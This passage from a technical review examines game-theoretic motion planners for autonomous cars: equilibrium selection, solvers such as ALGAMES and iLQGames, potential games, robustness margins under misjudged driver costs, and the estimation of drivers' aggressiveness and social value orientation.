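Car 1's best response is to arrive at 5 or at t₂ − 2, whichever is earlier. Car 2's is to arrive at 5 or at t₁ + 2, whichever is later. Every t₁ from 3 to 5, with t₂ = t₁ + 2, satisfies both conditions. At (3, 5) car 1 makes the whole adjustment, at (5, 7) car 2 makes it, and in between they share it. At (4, 6), for example, neither car can improve its own outcome alone, because car 1 would have to arrive later or car 2 earlier, and either change would bring them too close together.

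A Stackelberg leader would pick one end of this range. If car 1 commits first, it arrives at 5 and car 2 has to wait until 7. If car 2 commits first, it arrives at 5 and car 1 has to hurry through at 3. Le Cleac'h and colleagues prefer Nash equilibria partly because of this advantage to the leader. When each car's cost depends only on its own motion, a leader that commits to a whole trajectory can ignore the collision constraint and leave the follower to avoid the crash.

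The KKT conditions give the two cars' multipliers on the shared gap:

λ₁ = 2(5 − t₁) and λ₂ = 2w(t₂ − 5).

One way to select a single equilibrium is to require λ₁ = λ₂, which gives what is known as a normalised equilibrium, in the sense of Rosen. Substituting t₂ = t₁ + 2 leads to 5 − t₁ = w(t₁ − 3), and so to

t₁ = 3 + 2/(1 + w).

If w = 1, the cars arrive at 4 and 6. If w = 3, they arrive at 3.5 and 5.5, and car 1 makes more of the adjustment.

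Le Cleac'h and colleagues see equal multipliers as fair in a sense, because both cars are then penalised equally for violating the constraint. But this is fair only if the two cars' costs are on a common scale. Car 2's best response to any given arrival by car 1 is the same for every positive w, and so is the whole range of equilibria. The value of w matters only when the selection rule weighs one car's cost against the other's.

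Suppose car 1's planner assumes w = 1, while car 2's planner uses the correct value, 3, and assumes car 1's planner does too. Car 1 plans for (4, 6) and arrives at 4. Car 2 plans for (3.5, 5.5) and arrives at 5.5. The actual gap is 1.5 seconds, although both planned for 2. The hard constraint does not prevent this, because each planner applies it to the other car's predicted arrival.

If car 1's planner makes the opposite mistake, assuming 3 when the truth is 1, the cars arrive at 3.5 and 6. The gap is then 2.5 seconds, and the mistake costs time instead of safety. In general, if car 1's planner uses an estimate ŵ, the gap is

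2 + 2/(1 + w) − 2/(1 + ŵ).

With ŵ close to 0 and w very large, both cars plan to arrive at about 5 and the gap nearly disappears. Car 2 can correct the error if it notices early enough that car 1 is running late, since car 2's best response to car 1 arriving at 4 is to arrive at 6. The cars could also plan for a larger gap as a safety margin, but with these values of w they would have to plan for a gap of about 2.7 seconds to end up with 2 seconds.

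An error about car 2's preferred time distorts the calculation more, because it shifts the range of equilibria itself. If car 2 actually prefers to arrive at 4.5 seconds, for example, the range begins at t₁ = 2.5 instead of 3.

Full trajectory games have the same kind of freedom in many more dimensions. Each active distance constraint between two cars adds one equation but two multipliers, one for each car. In an equilibrium for three cars with 17 such constraints, Le Cleac'h and colleagues found 17 independent directions in which they could shift the solution and, after solving again, still have an equilibrium. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in the trajectories, and the two main ones each favoured one vehicle at the expense of the others. Their solver, ALGAMES, avoids the ambiguity by giving both cars' multipliers the same starting value and the same updates, so that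 they stay equal. This coordinates two cars that both run ALGAMES with the same cost functions, but a human driver has no particular reason to settle on the equilibrium with equal multipliers.

### Taking turns, or solving everything together

Iterated best response is the simplest way to look for an equilibrium. The planner starts with a guess at every car's plan, improves one car's plan while holding the rest fixed, moves on to the next car, and keeps cycling through the cars until no plan changes. Each step is an ordinary planning problem for one car. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) lists drone racing and autonomous driving among its applications.

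In the crossing example, the result depends on which car the planner updates first. Suppose the initial guess has both cars arriving at 5. If the planner starts with car 1, it moves that car's arrival to 3, leaves car 2 at 5, and stops. If it starts with car 2, it moves that car's arrival to 7 and leaves car 1 at 5. The car updated first makes the whole adjustment, and the other driver cannot see the update order.

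*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) cites a racing planner that used iterated best response to solve a two-car game twice a second. The planner treated the race as zero-sum, which makes the knowledge assumption fairly mild because the opponent's cost is the negative of the planner's own. Merging is not zero-sum, since both drivers lose if they collide, so a planner cannot derive the other driver's cost this way.

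Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm, iLQGames, updates all the players' strategies together. Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs can be solved exactly and efficiently, so the algorithm repeatedly solves approximations of that form. In each round, it simulates the players' current strategies, approximates the dynamics as linear and every player's cost as quadratic around the resulting trajectory, and solves the simpler game. It then moves the strategies a small step towards that solution. The algorithm's listed inputs include every player's running cost. The computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of players.

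iLQGames computes feedback strategies, whereas ALGAMES computes open-loop ones. An open-loop strategy is a timetable of controls. When a planner checks whether its car could do better, it assumes that the other cars will stick to their timetables whatever its own car does. A feedback strategy is a rule that gives a control for each situation, so the planner expects the others to react if its car departs from the plan. In the crossing example, if car 2 is committed to arriving at 6, car 1 can arrive no later than 4. If car 2 instead follows a rule of staying 2 seconds behind car 1, car 1 can arrive at 5 as it prefers. Feedback strategies describe driving better, but they also make more use of the other drivers' cost functions, which determine the reactions the planner expects. An open-loop planner can recover some of this responsiveness by replanning often.

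ALGAMES works on the stacked KKT conditions directly. It uses Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with linear ones and solves those. After each solution it raises the multipliers on any constraints that the plans still violate, increases the penalty for violating them, and solves again. Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared it with iLQGames on plans covering 5 seconds, averaging 100 runs for each case:

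| Scenario | Players | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Crossing | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| Crossing | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Crossing | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

The times for iLQGames at the crossing are irregular because it handles collision constraints through penalties, and with two and four players Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to make the penalty ten times larger to satisfy them. ALGAMES and iLQGames also look for different kinds of equilibrium, so the table compares computing times, not the quality of the driving. In a separate comparison on a simple problem, ALGAMES was 4 to 10 times faster than iterated best response.

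Both solvers are reliable on small problems. In 1,000 randomly varied three-car merges, ALGAMES failed to converge 5 times and iLQGames 3 times. ALGAMES typically failed when its starting guess had the rear car driving through the car in front.

As with ALGAMES, the starting guess influences which equilibrium iLQGames finds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran it from 500 random starts on a game in which three people swap places in a narrow hallway. Most runs ended in one of three patterns, which differ in who makes room for whom. In 5 runs, the simulated people came within half a metre of each other, although the target clearance was 1 metre.

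The steep rise in computing time from three cars to four is a problem in dense traffic. Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning*, dealt with it by splitting the traffic into smaller games. Cars belong to the same game if they can see each other, directly or through a chain of other cars. If a driver can see a car that cannot see them, the planner forecasts that car's motion at constant speed. They tested this in a simulator built from recorded roundabout traffic:

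| | One game for all | Smaller games |
|---|---|---|
| Average players in the largest game | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Time to plan | 6.43 s | 2.24 s |
| Collisions per 100 s | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Some of the collisions in the single large game happened because the solver could not find an adequate solution. Even the smaller games were far too slow for a simulation that needed ten decisions a second, though Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this to the complicated curves they used for the cars' paths. The planner controlled every car in the simulation, so the other drivers' objective functions always matched those used in its games. The researchers name this shared knowledge of objective functions as a limitation. They also doubt that inferring these functions would be easy here, since two cars may share a game only briefly.

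Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested iLQGames with people whose objectives the planner did not know. A small wheeled robot crossed a room where two people were walking, replanning every quarter of a second and solving each game in under 50 milliseconds. It assumed that each person wanted to reach a certain goal and to keep more than a metre away from everyone else. When one of them made a sharp right turn that the robot had not predicted, it had to revise its path, which a robot at walking pace has time to do. The researchers add that, because the model assumes everyone wants to avoid a collision, its plans may be less cautious than those of a planner that does not use a game.

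### Games with a single function to minimise

*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) uses potential games. In these games, when one player changes its plan and the others do not, a single function F changes by the same amount as that player's cost. A set of plans that minimises F is a Nash equilibrium, because any player that could lower its own cost by changing only its own plan would also lower F. The planner can therefore solve one optimisation problem instead of a separate one for each player in turn.

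Liu and colleagues show that a driving game has this property if each car's cost has the form

Each car i has the objective Jᵢ = α · (terms that depend only on car i) + β · (sum of Vᵢⱼ over the other cars j), where Vᵢⱼ = Vⱼᵢ.

The first part can include speed and comfort. The second can include collision penalties if each penalty is the same for both cars in a pair. F then contains every car's own terms, plus each pair's penalty counted once. If a driver puts less weight on closeness than the ego vehicle does, the pair's costs do not fit this form directly. Rescaling that driver's whole cost may restore the symmetry without changing the driver's best responses, but the planner must know the weights to do this.

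The crossing game between the two cars also has a potential if the gap remains as a constraint. Each car's cost depends only on its own arrival time, so the sum F = J₁ + J₂ is a potential. Minimising F subject to the gap gives arrival times of (4, 6) when w = 1 and (3.5, 5.5) when w = 3, the same as with equal multipliers. A wrong value of w therefore causes the same mismatch.

Liu and colleagues compared minimising F with iterated best response in simulations of five cars at a crossing. They used 5,000 random starting situations for each kind of traffic and set the ego vehicle's desired speed to 5 metres per second. Both methods use every car's cost function.

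| What the other cars did | Iterated best response: collisions, average speed | Minimising F: collisions, average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the equilibrium | 0, 4.18 m/s | 0, 3.93 m/s |
| Held a constant speed | 61, 3.70 m/s | 0, 3.21 m/s |
| Accelerated at random | 106, 3.58 m/s | 14, 3.09 m/s |

Minimising F took 0.07 seconds on average, against 0.24 for iterated best response. It was also safer when the other cars departed from the assumed costs. Liu and colleagues explain that iterated best response may stop at any equilibrium, whereas minimising F finds the one that is best for the cars as a group. An ego vehicle that shares the yielding is presumably at less risk when the others do not yield. With F minimised, the ego vehicle also drove more slowly in every row of the table, which may account for some of the difference in collisions.

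The absence of collisions with constant-speed cars is encouraging, since those cars ignored the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a policy among simulated drivers who braked or accelerated to avoid collisions, and that policy hit constant-speed cars in 2,403 of 5,000 runs. But a constant-speed car is easy to predict once it has failed to slow down. The tests did not include drivers who responded strategically with different cost weights, and Liu and colleagues leave unknown cost functions to future work.

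### Solvers from 2026

*Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) presents a planner that saves time by not solving each game completely. It starts from the previous solution, shifted forward by one step, and improves it with only two or three rounds of Newton's method before the cars move again 0.24 seconds later. This spreads the work over time and relies on successive games being nearly the same. In simulations of five cars at a crossing, the planner needed much less computing time than a solver that searched for the full solution at every step. A version that reuses the second derivatives from the first round was faster still but usually less accurate.

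Liu and Liu found that the approximation's errors were small while the cars were approaching or leaving the crossing. The errors were larger around the middle, where the cars are close together and the game changes quickly from one step to the next. Accuracy matters most at that point, although the errors stayed bounded throughout the simulation. Because the method uses the potential-game form, the planner needs every car's reference speed and assumes that both cars in a pair incur the same penalty for being close.

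Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, focus on lane choice, which trajectory solvers handle badly because it is discrete. For one car at a time, they find the stretches of each lane that the other cars leave free at each moment. They link these stretches into a network wherever the car could drive from one to the next. The car's best response is the route through this network that best meets its objective, and this route sets both its lanes and its speeds. The cars take turns, as in ordinary iterated best response.

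This method guarantees that, in the long run, no car can lower its cost by more than some error ε by changing its plan alone, provided every best response is within ε of the true optimum. Käfer and colleagues cannot prove that the errors stay within such a limit, but the approximation they use was very accurate in their simulations. The method is not yet suitable for use on the road. It took 297 seconds to solve a game covering about 9 seconds of driving, with six cars, two of them merging from a lane that ends. The equilibrium can also depend on the starting plans and the order in which the cars take their turns.

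Käfer and colleagues ran 100 further simulations with four cars, drawing each car's preferences at random. Desired speeds ranged from 80 to 160 km/h, and the penalty for missing the desired speed varied over a tenfold range. The drivers were more varied than in most of these tests, but the planner received every drawn value. The simulations therefore show that it can handle different drivers, but not that it can handle drivers whose preferences it doesn't know.

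Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested their planner with a real car and a human driver. The planner looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither vehicle could lower its cost by changing only its own plan. For any pair, it estimates how much each vehicle could lower its cost this way and adds the two amounts. The total is zero at an equilibrium, so the planner searches for a pair with a total of zero, using a particle swarm. The swarm is a set of candidate pairs that move through the range of possibilities, each drawn towards the best pair it has found and the best that any of them has found.

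The search took an average of 19.5 milliseconds with 50 possible plans per vehicle and 48.5 milliseconds with 160, and it reached a total of zero in both cases. The planner samples the alternatives instead of checking all of them, so zero means it found no better plan, but one may still exist. The method handles only two vehicles so far.

On a closed track near Versailles, an autonomous Renault Zoé met a human-driven car at a crossing without traffic lights. Both cars were turning left. In one encounter, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the human without stopping. In another, it crossed first while the human was still some way off, so there was little to negotiate. Naidja and colleagues gave the human a cost function with the same structure as the Zoé's, covering safety, comfort and travel time, and they do not describe estimating the driver's priorities. The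 two encounters show that the planner can work on a real vehicle with a cooperative driver, but not what happens when the driver cares much more about time than the planner assumes, as car 2 did at the crossing.

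## Why the assumption fails, and how much error an equilibrium can absorb

On a public road, a car usually has to approximate another driver's cost function with an average over many drivers. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving*, point out that a cost function calibrated on typical behaviour may not fit the driver ahead, because people have their own habits and styles.

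### What the ego vehicle cannot look up

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a Nash game reproduces real driving at four junctions in Washington, D.C. The model gives each driver ten parameters, including a desired speed, a delay in noticing what others do, and weights on acceleration, following distance and avoiding conflicts. The researchers fitted these parameters separately for each of 819 recorded cars, then predicted the driving of 96 other cars using the average parameters of drivers making the same kind of movement at the same kind of junction, with or without traffic signals.

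| What the model had for each car | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Its own fitted parameters, its end point and arrival time | 1.00 m |
| Group averages, its end point and arrival time | 2.47 m |
| Group averages and its end point | 4.33 m |
| Group averages and its route only | 7.42 m |

The 1.00-metre figure is too low because it comes from the same cars that Khakpour and colleagues used for the fitting, so the gap between 1.00 and 2.47 metres overstates how much drivers differ. Drivers still differ within each group, since identical average drivers reproduced only 81% of the recorded spread in cars' average speeds when the end point was unknown.

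The larger increases come from not knowing where a car will be about eight seconds later, or when it will get there. Roughly 90% of the squared error in the last row lies along the car's path, so the error is mostly in timing. Some of it arises because the recordings omit traffic-signal phases. Even in that row, the model was given the car's route, whereas a planner on the road may also have to predict whether an oncoming car will turn.

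More recordings of ordinary traffic may not help estimate how much weight a driver puts on avoiding conflicts, which is the preference a planner most needs to know in a tight merge. Khakpour and colleagues could not identify this weight for 71% of the 55 drivers they checked, because the recorded cars seldom came close enough for it to affect their movements. When cars do come close, the weight matters a great deal. In 93 simulated encounters with tightly timed arrivals, where the game controlled both cars and gave them the same weight, 48% ended in a collision with a weight of 10 and 12% with a weight of 1,000.

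Autonomous cars from different makers have a similar problem with each other. Another maker's planner may weigh delay against distance differently or select a different equilibrium. If its designers trained it directly on driving data, it may not have an explicit cost function.

Even with the right cost function, a model could not fully predict a human driver. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that people do not reason with the unlimited strategic depth that an equilibrium assumes. Drivers may also be playing a different kind of game from the one assumed, since Li and colleagues found both simultaneous and sequential speed changes in recorded merges.

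### Reasons to make the assumption anyway

The assumption is most plausible within a single fleet, where cars can run the same planner with the same weights and could send each other their destinations by radio. This doesn't help when they meet human drivers or cars from other fleets. It also doesn't determine which car goes first, as Kataria and colleagues' tests showed when the Nash cars stalled.

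A more general defence is that a planner can have the wrong costs and still choose the right action, as M does in the merge example if it only slightly misjudges T. Frequent replanning may also limit the damage from errors that do change the action.

### Half the smallest loss

*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) defines the robustness margin of an equilibrium as the largest error the cost functions can contain before it might stop being an equilibrium. For a game with finitely many actions, a short calculation gives the margin.

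Let a* be an equilibrium of the game that the planner solves, using estimated costs Ĵ. If player i alone switches to another action, the result is some other combination of actions b. According to the estimates, the switch costs player i

χ = Ĵᵢ(b) − Ĵᵢ(a*).

Now suppose that every true cost lies within δ of its estimate. In the worst case, a* costs player i δ more than the planner thinks and b costs δ less. The true loss from switching is then χ − 2δ. Player i has no reason to switch as long as this is zero or more, which requires δ ≤ χ/2. The same must hold for every player and every possible switch, so the smallest loss determines the margin:

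μ(a*) = ½ · (the smallest loss any player suffers by deviating alone).

This agrees with Theorem 2 of the paper. Its proof shows that no error up to the margin μ can break the equilibrium, whatever the error's pattern, then constructs an error just above μ that does. Some much larger errors are harmless. For example, adding 100 to all of T's costs would not change any of its decisions.

In the merge example, M would lose 3 by leaving the go/yield equilibrium, since waiting costs it 4 instead of 1. T would lose 8, since holding costs it 10 instead of 2. The margin is half the smaller loss, or 1.5. But M's planner knows M's own costs. If only T's costs are uncertain, the margin is half of 8, or 4. At that limit, yielding and holding both cost T 6, so T has no preference between them.

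The aggressive driver, for whom yielding costs 12, is outside this margin. The estimate of 2 is wrong by 10, and T gains 2 by holding instead of yielding. For errors beyond the margin, Liu and colleagues use an existing theorem that limits how much any player could gain by deviating. For this driver, that limit is 20, which is ten times the actual gain and twice the cost of the failed merge. The limit is valid but too loose to be much help to a planner deciding whether to go.

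### Three cars and two lanes

Liu and colleagues tested the margin on three simulated cars in one lane of a two-lane motorway. Car 3 is closing on the slower car 1, and each car chooses a lane. A lane change costs 1, each time step of a predicted collision costs 4, and breaking a right-of-way rule costs 1. The game has two equilibria, one in which car 3 changes lanes and one in which car 1 does.

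The right-of-way costs differ between the two cars in a pair, so this is not a potential game, and the planner cannot find an equilibrium by minimising a single function. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the game with the closest potential game, which took about 0.05 seconds to compute. This changed the costs by at most 0.125. Both equilibria had a margin of 0.5, so both were also equilibria of the original game. The new game's potential function was lowest when car 3, the car behind, changed lanes, as the right-of-way rule requires.

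In the example, Liu and colleagues introduced the error of 0.125 themselves instead of taking it from a misjudged driver, and they could measure it because they had both games. To use the margin with a real driver, a planner would need a bound on the error in its estimate of that driver's costs, and the method does not provide one.

### Finer choices, smaller margins

The margin also depends on how finely the planner divides the possible actions. Liu and colleagues note that the margin is larger when a car chooses among accelerations of −3, −1, 1 and 3 metres per second squared than when it can choose any whole number from −3 to 3. They suggest games may be more reliable for predicting whether a driver will yield than for predicting how hard the driver will brake.

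With continuous choices, the margin falls to zero, because two nearly identical plans have nearly identical costs. In the crossing-time game with equal weights, where the cars arrive at 4 and 6 seconds, the margin would be 0.625 if the cars could choose only half-second slots and 0.105 with tenth-of-a-second slots. It keeps shrinking as the slots get shorter. The margin is therefore of little use for the trajectory games that most Nash planners solve. A zero margin is not necessarily dangerous, since a small error in the costs may shift the plans only slightly.

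Small shifts can also compound. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, studied players who each compute an equilibrium from their own guess at the game. They define the game-to-real gap as a player's actual cost minus the cost it expected. They proved that in quadratic network games, arbitrarily small differences between the players' guesses can produce arbitrarily large gaps.

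A two-player example shows how. Let player i choose a number uᵢ at a cost of

½uᵢ² − uᵢ(p · uⱼ + εᵢ),

so that its best response is uᵢ = p · uⱼ + εᵢ. The closer p is to 1, the more strongly each player's choice pulls up the other's. Suppose ε is 1 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2, and each assumes that the other's value is the same as its own. If p = 0.9, player 1 chooses 10 and expects player 2 to do the same, but player 2 chooses 9. Player 1's cost is −41 instead of the expected −50, a gap of 9. If p = 0.99, the same mistake produces a gap of 990.

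The expected benefit also grows, from 50 to 5,000, so in this example player 1 loses about a fifth of it in both cases. The theorem is also not about driving. Ferguson and colleagues have in mind players who plan well ahead and have little chance to revise their plans. A car that replans several times a second is better placed than those players if it uses what it observes.

### Correcting the prediction instead of the costs

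The 2022 paper by Liu, Tseng and colleagues starts from the same potential games but adds a way to use the other cars' observed behaviour. Their planner does not try to estimate anyone's cost function, because they think a traffic encounter may be too short to provide enough data. It has two parts, a predictor and a corrector, and runs through the following steps every half-second:

1. Solve the game with typical cost functions for the other drivers, and predict everyone's accelerations.
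2. Compare each car's last observed acceleration with the one the game had predicted for it.
3. Add the difference to every step of the new prediction.
4. Find the ego vehicle's best response to the corrected prediction, using its own cost function.

If a⁺ is the predicted acceleration and a* the actual one, the corrected prediction for a future time τ is

a⁺(τ) + [a*(t − 1) − a⁺(t − 1)],

where t − 1 is the previous time step. Suppose the planner predicted that T would brake at 2 metres per second squared, and T braked at only 0.5. If the game again predicts braking at 2, the planner now expects 0.5. The idea is that a driver who was more aggressive than expected a moment ago will probably remain so. Liu and colleagues prove that if the difference changes slowly, the ego vehicle's plan approaches its best response to what the others really do.

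They also limit the error in the corrected prediction. If the actual and predicted accelerations change by at most K₁ and K₂ each second, the error after s seconds is at most (K₁ + K₂) · s. They suggest 1.47 metres per second cubed for K₁, based on recorded highway driving, and the same value for K₂. The limit is then 2.94 metres per second squared after one second and 5.88 after two. The simulated cars could accelerate or brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, so after two seconds the limit excludes almost none of the possible errors.

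The method's safety guarantee holds over the planning period if the ego vehicle has a plan that is safe against every error within the limit, and if its cost function makes it choose such a plan. With limits this wide, dense traffic may leave no such plan. Even if one exists now, one may not exist at the next step, because the ego vehicle cannot control the other cars.

### What the corrector achieved

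Liu and colleagues ran 500 simulations of two cars meeting on a narrow road and 500 of five cars at a crossing. The other cars' cost functions had the form the ego vehicle assumed, but different parameters. On the narrow road, the other car weighted keeping its own speed and position, relative to avoiding a collision, up to ten times as heavily as the ego vehicle assumed. At the crossing, the factor was up to 100, and the other cars' desired speeds were up to 15 metres per second when the ego vehicle assumed 5. Liu and colleagues do not specify what the other cars assumed about the ego vehicle.

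For comparison, they tested the predictor without the corrector, and a controller that intervenes only when the cars are about to violate a constraint on their distance and closing speed.

| Planner | Narrow road: collisions, average speed deviation | Crossing: collisions, average speed deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 264, 0.11 m/s | 28, 1.00 m/s |
| Safety constraint | 37, 0.90 m/s | 78, 0.74 m/s |
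| Predictor and corrector | 0, 0.20 m/s | 0, 1.56 m/s |

The predictor alone also replanned every half-second, but it still collided in more than half of the narrow-road runs. Replanning gave it the cars' new positions but did not correct its mistake about the other driver. Replanning is therefore a weak defence of the assumption when the planner keeps using the wrong objectives. The corrector removed the collisions, though it made the ego vehicle depart slightly further from its desired speed than the predictor alone did.

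No collisions in 500 runs is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6%. The simulated drivers also suited the method, because their weights stayed the same throughout each encounter. If a driver first held speed and then changed their mind, the last correction would be in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues also tested the planner on recorded traffic from Interstate 80 in California, where it replaced the human driver in ten merging cars. It merged every time, at about the same average speed as the human drivers, and kept a larger minimum distance than they had in eight of the ten merges. They report that the planner was safer wherever that distance was below 40 metres, but in one such merge it came within 20 metres when the human had stayed 25 away. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the planner.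 Those movements also included any room the drivers had made for the original merging car.

### An equilibrium the other car may not play

Even when an equilibrium has a large robustness margin, the other car may not follow it. In the three-car example, both equilibria have a margin of 0.5. If car 1 expects car 3 to change lanes and car 3 expects car 1 to do so, both stay in their lanes and remain on course for a collision, even though both have the costs right.

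The more dangerous plan can have the larger margin. If only T's costs are uncertain in the merge example, go/yield has a margin of 4, while wait/hold has a margin of 1.5 because T would lose 3 by yielding. But M's cost is 10 if it goes and T unexpectedly holds, whereas it stays at 4 if M waits and T unexpectedly yields. The margin measures how much error T's decision can absorb, but not what M loses if T decides differently.

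*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a similar example in which a car approaches a parent and daughter who are about to cross the road. In the car's best equilibrium, it maintains its speed and they wait. If they cross anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so even a small chance of this makes the plan unattractive. Slowing down while they wait would protect both sides with little loss of payoff, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, so a planner that considers only equilibria would never choose it.

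The corrector can respond only after another car departs from the predicted equilibrium. It also treats the corrected accelerations as fixed when it chooses the ego vehicle's final plan, so it ignores how the other cars would react to a change in that plan. Sometimes there is no departure to observe. If M waits on the ramp, the ordinary driver and the aggressive driver both hold their speed, as the planner predicts, so the correction is zero for both. Their behaviour differs only once M starts to move into the gap.

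## Estimating a driver's traits by watching and by probing

In the merge example, M can learn what kind of driver T is only from T's reaction. The smallest change to the standard formulation keeps the form of T's cost function but treats one trait as unknown. The planner updates a belief about that trait during the encounter. Some planners only watch the other driver, while others choose actions partly to provoke a revealing reaction, and this probing takes extra time or adds risk.

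### Aggressiveness

Yoo and Langari set a driver's aggressiveness by hand, but the controller in *A Game Theoretic Model Predictive Controller With Aggressiveness Estimation* (2019) estimates it for a car changing lanes among several others. The car switches on its turn signal and solves a Stackelberg game with each driver it might move in front of. It uses the equilibria to choose one target driver, estimates that driver's aggressiveness from how the two cars interact, and completes the lane change using receding-horizon planning. In controllers of this kind, aggressiveness determines how the other driver weighs free space against safety, while the rest of the payoff keeps the form the designers chose.

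In some tests the surrounding cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for keeping a gap to the car in front, and in others people drove them. The controller changed lanes safely in both kinds of test. Human drivers make this a harder test than most simulations, but nobody knows a person's true aggressiveness, so a safe lane change does not prove that the estimate of it was right.

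*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) uses aggressiveness without any cost function. It observes traffic for five seconds, scores each driver on signs such as speeding, overtaking and weaving, and lets the most aggressive driver go first. Chandra and Manocha report at least 10–20% fewer collisions and deadlocks, on average, than with methods based on reinforcement learning, game theory or neural networks. An auction program ranks all the drivers to set the order, so the method works only if everyone follows it. An ego vehicle acting alone can let an aggressive driver past, but it cannot assign turns to the other drivers.

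### One reaction, one update

Planners usually revise their beliefs about a driver's type with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to do what the driver just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a driver model simple enough to work through by hand. When a car in the next lane may merge ahead, a cautious driver aims for a speed slightly below that car's, and an aggressive driver for one slightly above it. The driver's acceleration is proportional to the difference between the target speed and the current speed, plus random noise.

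Suppose M and T are both doing 10 metres per second, the two types aim for 8 and 12, and T closes half of the difference each second. A cautious T then accelerates at −1 metre per second squared on average, and an aggressive T at +1. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. M starts with no idea which type it faces, so p, the probability that T is aggressive, is 0.5. M then sees T brake gently, at −0.5. The bell curve around −1 has a height of 0.352 at that point, and the curve around +1 has a height of 0.130. The new probability is

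p = (0.5 × 0.130) / (0.5 × 0.130 + 0.5 × 0.352) = 0.27.

In the merge example, going was better than waiting only when p was below 1/3. If the cautious driver in this example corresponds to the ordinary driver in the merge example, observing one gentle touch of the brakes changes M's best action from waiting to going. A second observation of −0.5 lowers p to 0.12.

If M is too far away to affect T, both types drive at their desired speed. The two curves then coincide, so the update multiplies both probabilities by the same number and p stays at 0.5 however long M watches.

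The rule can also make a planner far too confident, because Zhu and colleagues treat the noise at each time step as independent. With ten observations a second, one second of gentle braking at −0.5 would reduce the odds that T is aggressive to about 1 in 22,000. But a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later for the same reason, so ten such observations contain much less evidence than ten independent ones. The driver may also be braking for a reason unrelated to M, such as a slow car ahead of T.

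### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how a person divides rewards between themselves and somebody else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into driving games as an angle φ. Driver 1 maximises

g₁ = cos(φ₁) · r₁ + sin(φ₁) · r₂,

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. An egoistic driver has an angle near 0° and counts only r₁. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs the two rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only r₂. A competitive driver, near −45°, wants to do better than the other.

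The angle can change what the aggressive T does when M goes. Holding costs each car 10, while yielding costs T 12 and M only 1. With costs in place of rewards, T yields if

12 cos φ + 1 sin φ < 10 cos φ + 10 sin φ,

which means tan φ > 2/9, or an angle above about 12.5°. A driver who hates to give way may still do so out of slight consideration for M.

Schwarting and colleagues' planner estimates the angle by solving the game for several candidate values and checking which predicted path is closest to the driver's actual path. This requires both drivers' reward functions, which the researchers learned from recorded driving. An error in those functions causes an error in the estimated angle, because a driver who yields may be considerate or may simply not mind yielding.

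They tested the predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. In the merge they describe in detail, the game covered two cars and the planner treated the rest as obstacles.

| Prediction model | Squared position error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| No game: other cars are obstacles that keep their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
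| Game with an angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline improvement of 25% compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of using a game at all. Re-estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic game. Both percentages are for squared errors. In metres, the typical reduction from the first row to the last is about 13%.

The last row beats even the best fixed angle, which suggests that the angle is not a stable trait. In the same example, the driver on the main road looks egoistic at first, becomes more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and looks egoistic again after the merge. Here SVO seems to describe what the driver is doing at the moment, whereas psychologists measure it as a lasting preference. Schwarting and colleagues also found merging drivers more competitive than the others, perhaps partly because a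 driver whose lane is about to end has to push in.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that the formula requires each reward to belong to one driver or the other, whereas avoiding a collision benefits both. If the same collision penalty appears in r₁ and r₂, its total weight is cos φ + sin φ. This weight is 1 for an egoistic driver, 1.41 for a prosocial one and 0 for a competitive one at −45°, who would be indifferent to a crash that hurt both equally. Schwarting and colleagues impose safety as a separate constraint, so their planner doesn't depend on this weight alone.

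In simulations by Schwarting and colleagues, the ego vehicle had to merge next to a driver with a true angle of 80°. Its estimate from watching the driver was inaccurate and uncertain while the cars had little effect on each other. The estimate converged quickly to the true value as the ego vehicle neared the end of its lane, then drifted away again after the merge. They conclude that a planner can estimate such a trait only while the interaction has a real effect on the driver.

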